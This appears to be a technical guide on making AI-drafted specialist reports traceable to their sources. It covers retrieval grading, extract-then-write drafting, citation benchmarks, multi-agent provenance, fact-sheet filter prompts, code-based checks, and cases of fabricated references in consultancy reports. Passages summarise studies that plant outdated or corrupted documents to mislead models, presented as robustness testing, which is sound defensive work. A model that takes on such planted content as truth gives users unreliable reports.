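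Two physicians found unsupported comparisons with earlier examinations in 9 of 22 RG-MVR reports and 20 of 22 baseline reports, and unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 7 and 15, respectively. Copying from other patients' reports could produce both kinds of error, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering. At least one incorrect or unsupported statement still appeared in 20 RG-MVR reports and all 22 baseline reports. The review was exploratory and was not designed as a blinded study. The researchers later identified which system had written each report by matching the text.

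### Grading documents before the model reads them

General reference material can also add errors, because much of what a search returns is irrelevant. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check the evidence and answers for 200 medical questions. Only 22 per cent of the top 16 passages were relevant. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per answer. Without retrieval, 68 per cent of its answers had no factual errors, and retrieval lowered that share by 6 percentage points.

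Document grading adds a check between searching and writing. A model scores each retrieved document against the request, and the system drops or replaces the poor ones. In a well-known version, Corrective RAG, a small language model gives each document a score from −1 to 1, and the system then follows one of three paths:

1. If at least one document scores above 0.59, the system splits the documents into pieces of three sentences, drops pieces that score below −0.5 and passes on the best five.
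2. If every document scores below −0.99, it discards them all and searches the web.
3. In all other cases, it combines the retrieved text with web results.

Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the method with free components in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. On 1,385 questions about obscure subjects, grading the retrieved documents without web search raised accuracy from 51.4 to 54.4 per cent. The comparison system read only the top document, so some of this small gain may come from reading more text. Adding a Wikipedia search lowered accuracy to 53.2 per cent. In a specialist report, a web search would also bring in text from outside the source set, so when the retrieved documents are poor, it is safer to tell the editor that evidence is missing.

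Yalavarthi also examined nine examples to see which words most affected the scores. The grader mostly gave high scores to documents that contained the name in the question, whether or not they answered it. It usually approved the documents for questions about religion, yet only 5 per cent of the answers were correct. It rated 88 per cent of science questions as ambiguous. For the bridge, such a grader might approve any passage that mentions pier 2, including one about its drainage.

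The grading prompt can include criteria beyond a matching topic. *AuthorityBench* (2026) uses separate prompts to score relevance and utility, each from 0 to 9. Utility means that the passage also helps produce a correct answer. For a report, the grader should also check whether the passage is about the right subject and still applies.

Grading retrieved passages cannot supply evidence the search missed. In the tests by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, the retrieved passages covered only a third of the essential facts. A filter trained on the experts' judgements helped on only some medical question sets. The filter and a rewritten search query together raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, by up to 12 points compared with no retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and did not improve on the three where it already did well.

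Two other papers describe systems with a grading step but do not report what that step contributes. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches trusted sources first, moves to the open web if no document passes the grader, and declines to answer if that fails too. On four of five question sets, the retrieved text supported 79 to 86 per cent of the claims in factual answers. The remaining errors included figures for the wrong year or in different units, which a grader that checks only the topic would let through. The system in *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (Zhao, Xia and Li, 2026) retrieves ten medical statements that match an X-ray and keeps the five closest to the patient's history, but the retrieval module was tested only as a whole.

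### Weighing the model's findings against retrieved ones

A filter based on agreement needs an independent estimate of what the image shows. *RADAR* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gets this estimate from an image classifier. Its model first drafts a report, and the system keeps only the sentences about conditions that the classifier also predicts. The system then retrieves the two past reports whose predicted conditions, rather than images, best match those of the new image. It takes positive findings on the remaining conditions from these reports. The model lists the conditions it finds and writes the final report from both sets of sentences.

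On MIMIC-CXR, the average F1 across the 14 conditions rose from 0.402 to 0.460, but retrieval accounts for little of the rise. A version that listed the conditions before writing, without the agreed sentences or retrieved findings, reached 0.442. Adding the retrieved findings raised the score to 0.456, and then adding the agreed sentences raised it to 0.460. In a separate comparison, plain RAG with the same retrieved findings did about as well as a model that had trained for longer.

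RADAR requires the classifier's agreement for the model's own sentences but not for retrieved ones. In one case, the draft correctly described an enlarged heart, but a retrieved report mentioned fluid in the lungs, and the final report included the fluid although the radiologist had not mentioned it. Requiring the classifier's agreement for retrieved sentences too would not have caught this error, because the classifier had made the same mistake, and agreement between two systems is useful only to the extent that they make different errors.

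Other methods do the weighing inside the model. *ReFilter* (2026) combines a learned gate, which balances the model's knowledge with the retrieved text, and a filter that works on individual tokens. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, choosing what text to let in mattered more than balancing it afterwards. Removing the filter lowered the average score by 3.0 points, compared with 0.8 for removing the gate. The gate has little to balance for the invented bridge, because the model's memory is no help there.

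### Sources that are out of date or disagree

Retrieved text can be about the right subject but out of date, and similarity search does not detect this well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a policy that allows 30 days and its amended version that allows 60 get almost the same score for the same question. The paper cites VersionRAG, which records how versions of a document are related and answered 90 per cent of version-dependent questions correctly, compared with 58 per cent for plain RAG.

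In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents and then added one outdated document. With no instruction to trust it, the document overturned 30 per cent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 per cent of a Qwen model's. An instruction to follow the document raised these shares to 66 and 75 per cent. In a separate test, outdated documents overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

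A grounded pipeline normally instructs the model to rely on the retrieved text, and without that instruction the model may write from memory. Outdated text therefore has to be removed or clearly marked before the model receives it.

Models often keep using expired guidance when given only a date. In a further test with 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and question the same and varied only the date on which the models had to answer. Their answers changed only slightly. When the text also stated when the guidance stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 cases when the end date appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

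Ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points. It had little effect when documents had no dates, and incorrect dates could move outdated text to the top. Sometimes an older document is the right one. The 2024 record for the bridge is out of date on the current section loss, but the report needs it for the comparison with 8 per cent. The system should keep that record and label it, for example, "2024 measurement, replaced by the latest inspection for current condition".

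Two current sources may also disagree. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) scores the evidence in the retrieved passages, preserves disagreements when it combines the scores, and can withhold an answer when the evidence is uncertain. On ambiguous questions, the hallucination rate was 68.4 per cent without the scoring and 47.2 per cent with scoring but without the step that preserves disagreement. Even the lower rate is far too high for a report. If two valid inspection records give different figures, the draft should state both with their sources and leave the choice to the engineer.

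### Testing with deliberately wrong retrieval

To test how a pipeline handles bad documents, the tester has to supply some. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the simplest method, replacing each retrieved passage with a random one at a chosen probability. The number of passages stays the same, so any change in the answers comes from the passages' content. But a random passage about bearings is probably easier to ignore than a corrosion table for the wrong bridge, so mismatched cases like those in Idoko and colleagues' experiment make a harder test.

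The tester can also alter facts in otherwise correct passages. *In RAG We Trust?* did this with a small model and up to three corrupted passages. The model was scored as fooled in 0.4 per cent of runs with no corrupted passages, and in 35.7, 54.0 and 72.0 per cent with one, two and three. It also refused more often as more passages were corrupted, and at three, refusals began to replace copied errors. The model repeated changed names and figures at a rate of 15.2 per cent, but repeated negations added to the passages at a rate of only 1.1 per cent. Specialist reports contain many names and figures, so these are the details to alter first.

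For the invented bridge, three tests would cover the main risks:

- **Wrong subject:** replace the corrosion table with one from a neighbouring bridge. The draft should state that the section loss is missing.
- **Outdated source:** supply only the 2024 record. The draft may give 8 per cent as the 2024 figure, but not as the current one.
- **Altered figure:** change 12 per cent to 17 in the current record. A faithful draft will repeat 17 unless a second source exposes the error.

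The tester should also search drafts written without the planted text for the same false findings, to check whether they appear by coincidence. Finally, the tester should run the same pipeline with the correct documents and count how many required facts reach the draft, because a filter that rejected every document would pass the first two tests but leave the engineer with an empty report.

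## Drafting so that every claim can be traced to a source

Retrieval and screening control which text the model receives, but not how the model uses it. If a model reads dozens of passages and writes a finished section in one step, an editor cannot easily tell which passage each sentence came from. In extract-then-write drafting, the model first copies out the evidence and then writes only from the copies, which creates a record of each sentence's source.

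### Extracting first, then writing

The procedure has five steps:

1. The engineer or a model breaks the report into questions that the sources might answer, such as "What is the section loss at pier 2, and how has it changed?"
2. For each question, a model copies the exact words that answer it from the retrieved passages and records the document and page.
3. A model writes the section from these extracts alone.
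4. It attaches the number of the supporting extract to every claim.
5. Where no extract answers a question, it leaves a marked gap.

For the invented bridge, the second step might produce this list:

| Extract | Question | Words copied from the source | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Section loss at pier 2 | "Section loss, per cent of original cross-section"; "Pier 2: 12 (2024: 8)" | Inspection record, page 14 |
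| E2 | Cause of the corrosion | Not found | None |
| E3 | Work needed | "In my opinion pier 2 may need repainting before the next inspection" | Inspector's notes, page 31 |

A prompt for the writing steps could be:

> Write the section "Condition of pier 2" using only the numbered extracts below. After each claim, give the number of the extract that supports it, even if you have cited it before. Copy figures with their units and dates. If an extract gives an opinion or expresses doubt, name the speaker and keep any doubt. Show the working for any figure you calculate. Where an extract is marked "not found", write "GAP:" and state what is missing. Do not fill gaps from general knowledge.

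A good draft would then read: "Section loss at pier 2 is 12 per cent of the original cross-section, up from 8 per cent in 2024 (E1). GAP: cause of the corrosion (E2)."

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fill a required part of a report from memory when they lack evidence for it. The gap rule addresses this error. A template with a heading for the cause of corrosion could easily cause it, so the prompt has to permit an empty section.

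Extraction can also introduce errors. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, answered eight questions about journal articles with 86 to 98 per cent accuracy. But if the extracts are exact copies, an ordinary text search can confirm that the words occur in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies such a check to quotations that models supplied for their clinical claims. On its strictest count, 97.9 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims and 98.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's had a quotation that passed, compared with 34.4 per cent for the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The check confirms only that a quotation is genuine, so a quotation that passes may still omit the unit or date.

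The best evidence for writing from extracts comes from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026). It examines three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web, take notes and assemble a long report with citations. Its results suggest that combining sources is much harder than summarising one. In one of the systems, MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano summarised single documents and made mistakes in 0.9 per cent of the sampled sentences. The larger GPT-5 mini, which wrote chapters from many notes, made mistakes in 61.6 per cent. Mistakes included missing citations as well as hallucinations. The automatic judge matched human reviewers' labels on only 76 per cent of 50 sentences from another system, but the gap is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

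Hirsch and colleagues then changed Nvidia's AI-Q system so that the agent writing the report received extracts from single documents instead of another agent's notes. They measured citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that at least partly support their claim, as defined in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026). Over 50 queries, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. Adding one sentence that told the agent not to use information without citations raised recall almost as much, to 69.6 per cent. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even with extracts, about 30 per cent of the claims that needed a citation lacked full support.

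### A citation rule in practice: WueRAG

WueRAG, a system from the University of Würzburg, enforced citations in both the prompt and the code. *WueRAG at RAGTIME 2025*, by Wunderle, Schubert and colleagues, describes the system's entry in a Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) evaluation in which systems had to write reports from about a million English news articles.

For each request, GPT-4o wrote a search query and the system retrieved 30 documents. The system split them into passages, ranked these by keyword and by embedding, merged the two rankings, and gave GPT-4o the top five passages. The prompt required a source number in brackets at the end of every factual sentence. A program then deleted any sentence without a valid number. The program never compared a sentence with its source, so a false sentence with a valid number would have stayed in, although the paper describes this step as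 removing "unverified" sentences.

WueRAG had the highest F1 score on the English task, 0.421. This F1 combines two measures:

- Nugget coverage, which was 0.325, is the share of key facts listed by human assessors that the report contains.
- Sentence support, which was 0.734, measures how many of the report's sentences the cited documents support.

F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and support, 2 × coverage × support / (coverage + support), so it is low if either measure is low, and it is not the percentage of the report that was correct. Calculating F1 from the two averages would give 0.45 rather than 0.42, so the organisers probably calculated it for each of the 16 graded topics and then averaged the results. Roughly a quarter of the sentences lacked support despite the citation rule, and about two thirds of the key facts were missing.

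Wunderle and colleagues attribute the missing facts mainly to the search, which used one query even for requests with many parts. The prompt also specified the shortest possible answer, and the filter could only shorten it further. Reports averaged fewer than eight sentences, and three of the 122 were empty, probably because the filter had deleted everything. In a specialist report, the program should at least list what it deletes, so an editor can see whether it removed a required finding.

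### Existence, relevance and support

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, because it is about something else, or because it is on the right subject but does not support the claim. Whether the source supports the claim is the hardest to establish and matters most to the reader. Software can easily check whether the source exists, and this is worth doing because Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses cited by ten models and agents had probably never existed.

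Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured all three properties in web research reports by 14 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
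| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's citations nearly always led to a working page on the right topic, but fewer than half of those pages supported the claim. The method may exaggerate the problem, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation belonged only to the last one, and it counted uncertain cases as failures. The three companies have also released newer models since this test.

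When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92 per cent. They suggest that the models confused facts from different pages as the number of pages grew. If so, writing each section from its own short list of extracts should help, though they did not test this.

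A citation may also not show where the model got the statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites an analysis of a model's internal workings, which found that the decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model could therefore write a sentence from memory and add a plausible citation to it.

### How the benchmarks count

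Published figures for citation accuracy differ partly because the benchmarks measure different things. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asks systems to write literature surveys on the same subjects as 100 published surveys. A model collects the statements that have citations, finds the most relevant text on each cited page and judges whether the statement agrees with it. The match rate is the share of these statements judged to agree.

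*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. It pairs each statement with its cited page, merges pairs that repeat the same fact from the same page, and reports the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement. It also reports the average number of supported pairs per task, called effective citations.

*DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the conditions of a specialist report. Each of its 100 tasks has a few user files and a fixed collection of web pages, some useful, some misleading and some irrelevant. It measures factual accuracy as the share of claims that their sources support, and citation coverage as the share of necessary documents that the report cites.

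| Benchmark | What the percentage counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ReportBench | Statements with a citation | OpenAI Deep Research 78.9%, Gemini Deep Research 72.9% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Distinct pairs of statement and page | Perplexity Deep Research 90.2%, Gemini 81.4%, OpenAI 78.0% |
| DR³-Eval (factual accuracy) | Pairs of claim and source from a fixed collection | Claude Sonnet 4 87.0%, GPT-4.1 56.4% |
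| Hirsch and colleagues (citation recall) | All sentences that need a citation | AI-Q 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% |

The first two rows are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all those in the third. OpenAI's product did better than Google's on the first benchmark and worse on the second, so a ranking from one does not hold on the other.

The first three percentages leave out uncited claims. On ReportBench, OpenAI's reports averaged 88.2 statements with citations and 38.9 without. Counting the uncited ones as failures would lower the share of statements with a supporting citation from 79 to about 55 per cent. Models with web access judged 96 per cent of the uncited statements correct, so most were probably true, but they would still count as unsupported in a specialist report.

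According to *Thomson* (2026), models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim. A strict count of uncited claims therefore treats every later mention as unsupported. To avoid this, the evaluation in *Thomson* also checks whether a claim verified earlier in the report covers the later one. For the bridge report, it is simpler to repeat the citation, as the prompt requires.

Counting effective citations rewards long reports with many sources. Gemini averaged 111 effective citations per task and OpenAI 41, but *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that duplicate or poor sources can raise the count without adding much information. The benchmark's second version replaced this part of the scoring with a measure of how many relevant facts the report contains.

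Accuracy and completeness also don't always go together. When Xie and colleagues enlarged the document collection from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's factual accuracy fell only from 87.0 to 82.1 per cent, but its citation coverage fell from 64.7 to 48.5 per cent. Most of its claims still had support, but it missed more of the necessary documents. On the smaller collection, GPT-4.1's reports would have looked much more complete than they were, because they met 83 per cent of the task instructions although their sources supported only 56 per cent of their claims.

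All these figures depend on models acting as judges. In a deliberately difficult test in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight judge models scored an F1 of only 0.65 to 0.75 at recognising whether a source supports a claim, so small differences between systems mean little. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark covers the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the source's reliability.

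### Interpretation stated more firmly than the source

Some unsupported claims are hard to notice because they stay close to the source. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The tools were given a reporter's task of answering questions about 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the proposed US ban of TikTok. Each tool received five questions, from broad to very specific, with 10, 100 or all 300 documents, though ChatGPT could take at most 100.

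Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 per cent for NotebookLM. NotebookLM's citations may have helped, but the tools also used different models and handled documents differently, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the citations alone. One researcher labelled all the responses, and Hagar and colleagues present the rates as indicative rather than precise. Errors also clustered within responses, and Gemini's faulty responses averaged four hallucinations each.

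Most errors were interpretations that went further than the documents. Sometimes a tool described a document's purpose or audience, for example as "written for a general audience", with no basis in the text. In other cases it repeated a senator's opinion from a hearing about TikTok's dangers without attributing it to the senator. A citation to the hearing would be real and relevant, and a hurried reader might well accept it as support.

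The same could happen with extract E3 for the invented bridge. The inspector thinks that pier 2 "may need repainting", and a draft might read "Pier 2 requires repainting (E3)". The citation leads to the right line, but the draft presents the inspector's tentative opinion as fact. A text search can catch an invented quotation but not a missing "may", so the prompt instructs the model to keep the attribution and any expressed doubt, and an editor should compare the strength of each recommendation with its extract.

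### Passing claims from one agent to the next

When several agents share the work, one agent's output becomes the next one's evidence. Suppose the first agent summarises the bridge's inspection record and adds that road salt probably caused the corrosion. The second shortens this to "corrosion caused by road salt". The third finds that phrase among facts from the record and cites the record for it. These two small changes leave the report with a firm claim and a citation that does not support it.

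Hirsch and colleagues found similar chains in real systems. In one, a search agent fabricated a claim and the next two agents passed it on unchanged. In AI-Q, however, the agent that assembled the final reports introduced 84.7 per cent of their errors. In MS-Agent, some final reports cited an agent's internal notes instead of the source documents, so readers had no source to check.

Provenance is a record of where a claim came from and what supports it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether passing provenance along with each claim would limit such changes. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and sent each through five agents in turn. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, without any new evidence. In the baseline, the agents passed on only text. In the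 other version, they passed on a structured record containing the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history.

| After five agents | Text only | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with unchanged meaning, same model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Claims with unchanged meaning, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Unsupported additions in the output, same model throughout | 31% | 2% |
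| Unsupported additions in the output, five different models | 59% | 3% |

When five different models passed claims on as text only, a fifth of the final claims contradicted the original. Adding provenance almost eliminated these contradictions, but the experiment does not show which part of the record prevented them. The record had a separate field for the claim, which may have encouraged the agents to copy it instead of rewriting it, and Cao and Dou did not test that format without the provenance. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a report writer has to combine claims as well as pass them on.

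Provenance lets a later stage detect claims labelled "unsupported" and hold them back, but it does not verify them. In this experiment, the unsupported claims reached the end nearly intact, still without support. Holding them back also depends on the label surviving, and one of the five models, Mistral 7B, returned the complete record in only 64.6 per cent of cases. It is therefore safer to have ordinary code store the extracts and their status, and let the agents refer to the extracts only by number. If an agent then cites E2 for road salt, the code can look up E2, find "not found" and reject the sentence.

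## Testing the draft against fixed facts

Numbered extracts show where each claim came from, but a draft can still conflict with facts the engineer knew before running any model. A filter prompt has a model compare the draft with the fixed-fact sheet to find these conflicts. The term is not standard, and developers also use "validation prompt", "output guardrail" and "LLM-as-a-judge", though each of these covers many other checks too.

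### Running a filter prompt

The procedure has five steps:

1. The engineer chooses facts that are settled, relevant and stable. A settled fact has a document behind it that nobody disputes, a relevant one is likely to come up in the draft, and a stable one will not change before the report goes out.
2. The engineer writes down each fact with its unit, date and scope.
3. The system gives a model the draft and the sheet, but not the retrieved passages, which may describe other structures or earlier years.
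4. The model copies out any words in the draft that conflict with a fact, and then gives its verdict.
5. An accepted draft goes on to the next check. A rejected one goes back to the writing model with the conflicting words and the fact, or to the engineer.

For the invented bridge, the sheet could look like this:

| | Fact | Scope and date |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Construction finished in 1974 | The original structure, not later repairs |
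| F2 | Three spans | This bridge only |
| F3 | Weight limit of 40 tonnes per vehicle | In force on the date of the inspection |

The last column is meant to prevent false alarms, such as a model rejecting a correct sentence about a repair in 1998 or a recommendation to lower the limit to 30 tonnes.

The prompt could be:

> Compare the draft with the fixed facts below. For each fact, answer "agrees", "conflicts" or "not mentioned". If a fact conflicts, copy the conflicting words exactly from the draft. A statement about another structure or date is not a conflict. Ignore anything the facts do not cover. End with REJECT if any fact conflicts, and otherwise with ACCEPT.

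Asking the model for the draft's exact words lets an ordinary text search confirm that they are there, so the draft isn't rejected over a conflict the model made up. If the report has to state the weight limit, a "not mentioned" answer shows that the draft left it out.

Suppose the draft reads "The four-span bridge, built in 1974, has lost 12 mm of section at pier 2, up from 8 mm in 2024." The model should answer that F1 agrees, F2 conflicts with "four-span bridge" and the draft does not mention F3, so the verdict is REJECT. The writing model changes "four" to "three", and the second test ends in ACCEPT. The draft still gives the section loss as 12 mm, which neither test checks because section loss is not on the sheet.

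A conflict can also mean that the sheet is wrong. If the owner had lowered the weight limit from 40 to 36 tonnes and the latest record gave the new figure but the sheet did not, the filter prompt would reject a draft that correctly gave 36. An automatic loop would then change the report back to 40. Conflicts over anything that could have changed should therefore go to the engineer.

### How much a sheet can catch

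Suppose a draft contains N errors, and a fraction c of them concern facts on the sheet. Of those, the check misses a fraction m. It catches cN(1 − m) errors and none of the other (1 − c)N, so

share of all errors caught = c(1 − m)

The sheet covered one of the two errors in the bridge sentence, so c was a half. The model missed no conflicts (m was zero), so the check caught half the errors. In a full report c is likely to be much smaller. If c is 10 per cent and the model misses a fifth of the conflicts, the check catches 8 per cent of the errors. A perfect model would raise this only to 10 per cent, while doubling the sheet's coverage with the same model would raise it to 16 per cent. When c is small, time spent on the sheet helps more than a stronger model.

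The fraction c is the share of the report's errors that the sheet covers. A sheet that covers a tenth of the claims may well cover less than a tenth of the errors, because settled facts tend to be easy to get right. For example, the bridge's year of construction probably appears in half the documents about it, whereas the section loss at pier 2 appears in one table.

Adding the section loss to the sheet would catch the "12 mm", but an engineer who listed every finding would be writing most of the report by hand. It takes less work to add only the findings on which a decision depends, along with rules that apply to many findings, such as "Section loss is always a percentage of the original cross-section". That rule would catch the wrong unit at every pier without anyone looking up a figure.

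A verdict of ACCEPT is weak evidence that a draft is sound. If a draft has five errors, and the check has an independent 8 per cent chance of catching each one, it will accept the draft about 66 per cent of the time (0.92⁵).

A developer can estimate m by planting known conflicts in copies of a draft and counting how many the model detects. Estimating c takes more work because people have to check some complete drafts against the sources and count how many of the errors they find involve facts on the sheet.

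### Control questions

Some developers test the pipeline instead of the draft by asking it questions with known answers and rejecting the whole run if it gets one wrong. Companies that pay online workers to label data similarly mix in "gold" questions to identify inattentive workers. For the bridge, the developer could ask "How many spans does the bridge have?" or "What caused the corrosion at pier 2?" The correct answer to the second question is that the sources do not give a cause.

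Control questions are good at revealing faults that affect the whole run, such as an index that contains the wrong bridge's file, but they reveal little about errors with other causes. Suppose 20 of 100 runs use the wrong file, and the control question exposes 18 of them while the other 80 runs all pass. Suppose also that one draft in ten has a wrong unit, whichever file it used. Of the 82 runs that pass, 2 used the wrong file, so that risk has dropped from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent, while the risk of a wrong unit is still 10 per cent.

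An easy question is an even weaker test. Hirsch and colleagues found far more mistakes in chapters that combined many notes than in summaries of single documents, so a correct answer about the number of spans is weak evidence that a section combining several inspections is accurate. If the bridge is well known, the model may answer from memory even if the index is empty. The question should therefore be about something found only in the source set.

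A model may also contradict its own answer in the draft, for example by answering "three" when asked how many spans a bridge has and then writing "four-span bridge" in the report. Only checking the draft itself would catch this, so control questions make more sense before drafting, as a test of the set-up, and a filter prompt afterwards.

### Checks that a program can do

Filter prompts are most useful for facts that a draft can express in many ways. "A bridge from the sixties" conflicts with F1 and "suitable for 44-tonne lorries" conflicts with F3, although neither phrase looks much like the entry on the sheet. When a fact has a fixed form, ordinary code is usually better because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

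| Check | Facts it suits | Use in the invented bridge report | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup | References, court cases, asset numbers | Find the bridge's number in the owner's register | A real source that does not support the claim |
| Number and unit matching | Measurements copied from a source | Look for "12 mm" in the cited extract | The right figure for the wrong pier |
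| Date order | Events and sources with known dates | Reject any repair before 1974 | A wrong date in a plausible order |
| Totals | Sums, differences and percentages | Recalculate the rise from 8 to 12 as 50 per cent | Correct arithmetic on wrong figures |
| Allowed values | Units, grades, codes and ranges | Require "per cent" after every section loss | A wrong value within the range |
| Ontology rules | Required items and the links between them | Require exactly one current weight limit | A wrong value of the right kind |
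| Inserted figures | Numbers from a table or database | Put "12 per cent" into the text by code | A false description of a correct number |

The program should compare each figure with the extract that the sentence cites, rather than with the whole record. Extract E1 contains "12" and "per cent" but no millimetres, so "12 mm" would fail against it. If one of the steel plates listed elsewhere in the record happened to be 12 mm thick, a search of the whole record would find "12 mm" and pass the false claim. Matching against the cited extract will still raise false alarms over rounded and calculated figures. "Risen by half" appears nowhere in the record, so that claim needs the totals check instead.

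An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field, called classes, and of their properties. Bianchini, Bianchini and colleagues, in *MARTIALIS*, use one to check clinical histories and hospital discharge letters written by GPT-4o. After the model has written a document, the system converts the text into a graph of entities and relations and compares this with the ontology. The score is

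(properties present + classes present) / (properties required + classes required)

The system scored one clinical history 0.63, meaning it found 63 per cent of the required items. The score reflects whether a document mentions a therapy, for example, but not whether it names the right one. For the invented bridge, "four spans" would score the same as "three spans". Martialis still shows users the score as a measure of confidence in the text. It would make more sense as a check for omissions, and Bianchini and colleagues use low scores to trigger revision, not as a final grade. They report no miss rate for the validator.

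Inserting figures with code prevents some errors that a check would otherwise have to catch. *Fact and Fluency* describes a system in which code queries a database, calculates the figures and places them, with their names and units, in simple template sentences. A language model, told to use only the supplied facts, then turns these sentences into a report. The researchers checked the claims in 194 reports by hand and found that the supplied sentences supported 83.5 per cent of them and contradicted 2.5 per cent.

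Most of the rest, 13.8 per cent, were additions with no basis in the supplied facts. Some were harmless definitions, but GPT-4 also tended to end with a comment on the wider context. One report on wildfires ended by calling California's situation more severe than the national average, which the supplied facts did not show. GPT-4's reports averaged 31 claims, of which about five were additions of this kind. The models date from 2023, and current ones probably follow such an instruction better. Still, supplying correct figures prevented contradicted claims much more effectively than unsupported ones.

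The models in this system still wrote the numbers themselves. In a stricter version, the model writes a placeholder such as PIER2_LOSS, and code replaces it with "12 per cent of the original cross-section" after the draft is complete. The model then cannot change the unit, but it can still pick the placeholder for the wrong pier or write "down from" where the figures went up.

### Fabricated references in consultancy reports

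References are well suited to automated checking because a program can look up whether each work appears in a library catalogue or journal index. Several large consultancies have published reports with references that would have failed this check.

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a Deloitte review of the system behind its welfare compliance rules. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in it. According to Fortune (2025), the errors included citations of academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the $290,000 price. A journalist's enquiry about the errors, included in correspondence from DEWR, lists a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, with a publisher, year and page numbers. A corrected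 version of the review came out in October 2025, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes further corrections in February 2026.

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a second case, from Canada. The *Independent*, a local news outlet, examined a 526-page Deloitte report on healthcare staffing in Newfoundland and Labrador and found that it credited real researchers with papers they had not written. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte replied that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that the corrections did not affect the findings. But the report had drawn on invented papers for its conclusions about cost-effectiveness, so at least some of the false references supported its argument.

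GPTZero exposed the 2026 cases. The company sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, and its articles on the cases promote that software. It acknowledges that its citation checker raises false alarms more often than it misses errors, because the checker flags anything it cannot find online. The *Financial Times* verified the errors in the KPMG report, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and the organisations named in the false case studies disputed the claims about them. This confirms the errors but not their cause, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement in the report as unconfirmed.

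The KPMG report, from October 2025, presented companies around the world that were supposedly using AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* assessed its 45 citations twice, once for whether each one matches a real source and once for whether the likely source supports the claim. Combining the two sets of verdicts gives this table:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not assessed |
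|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely matches a real source | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Likely source found, but with wrong details | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to identify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

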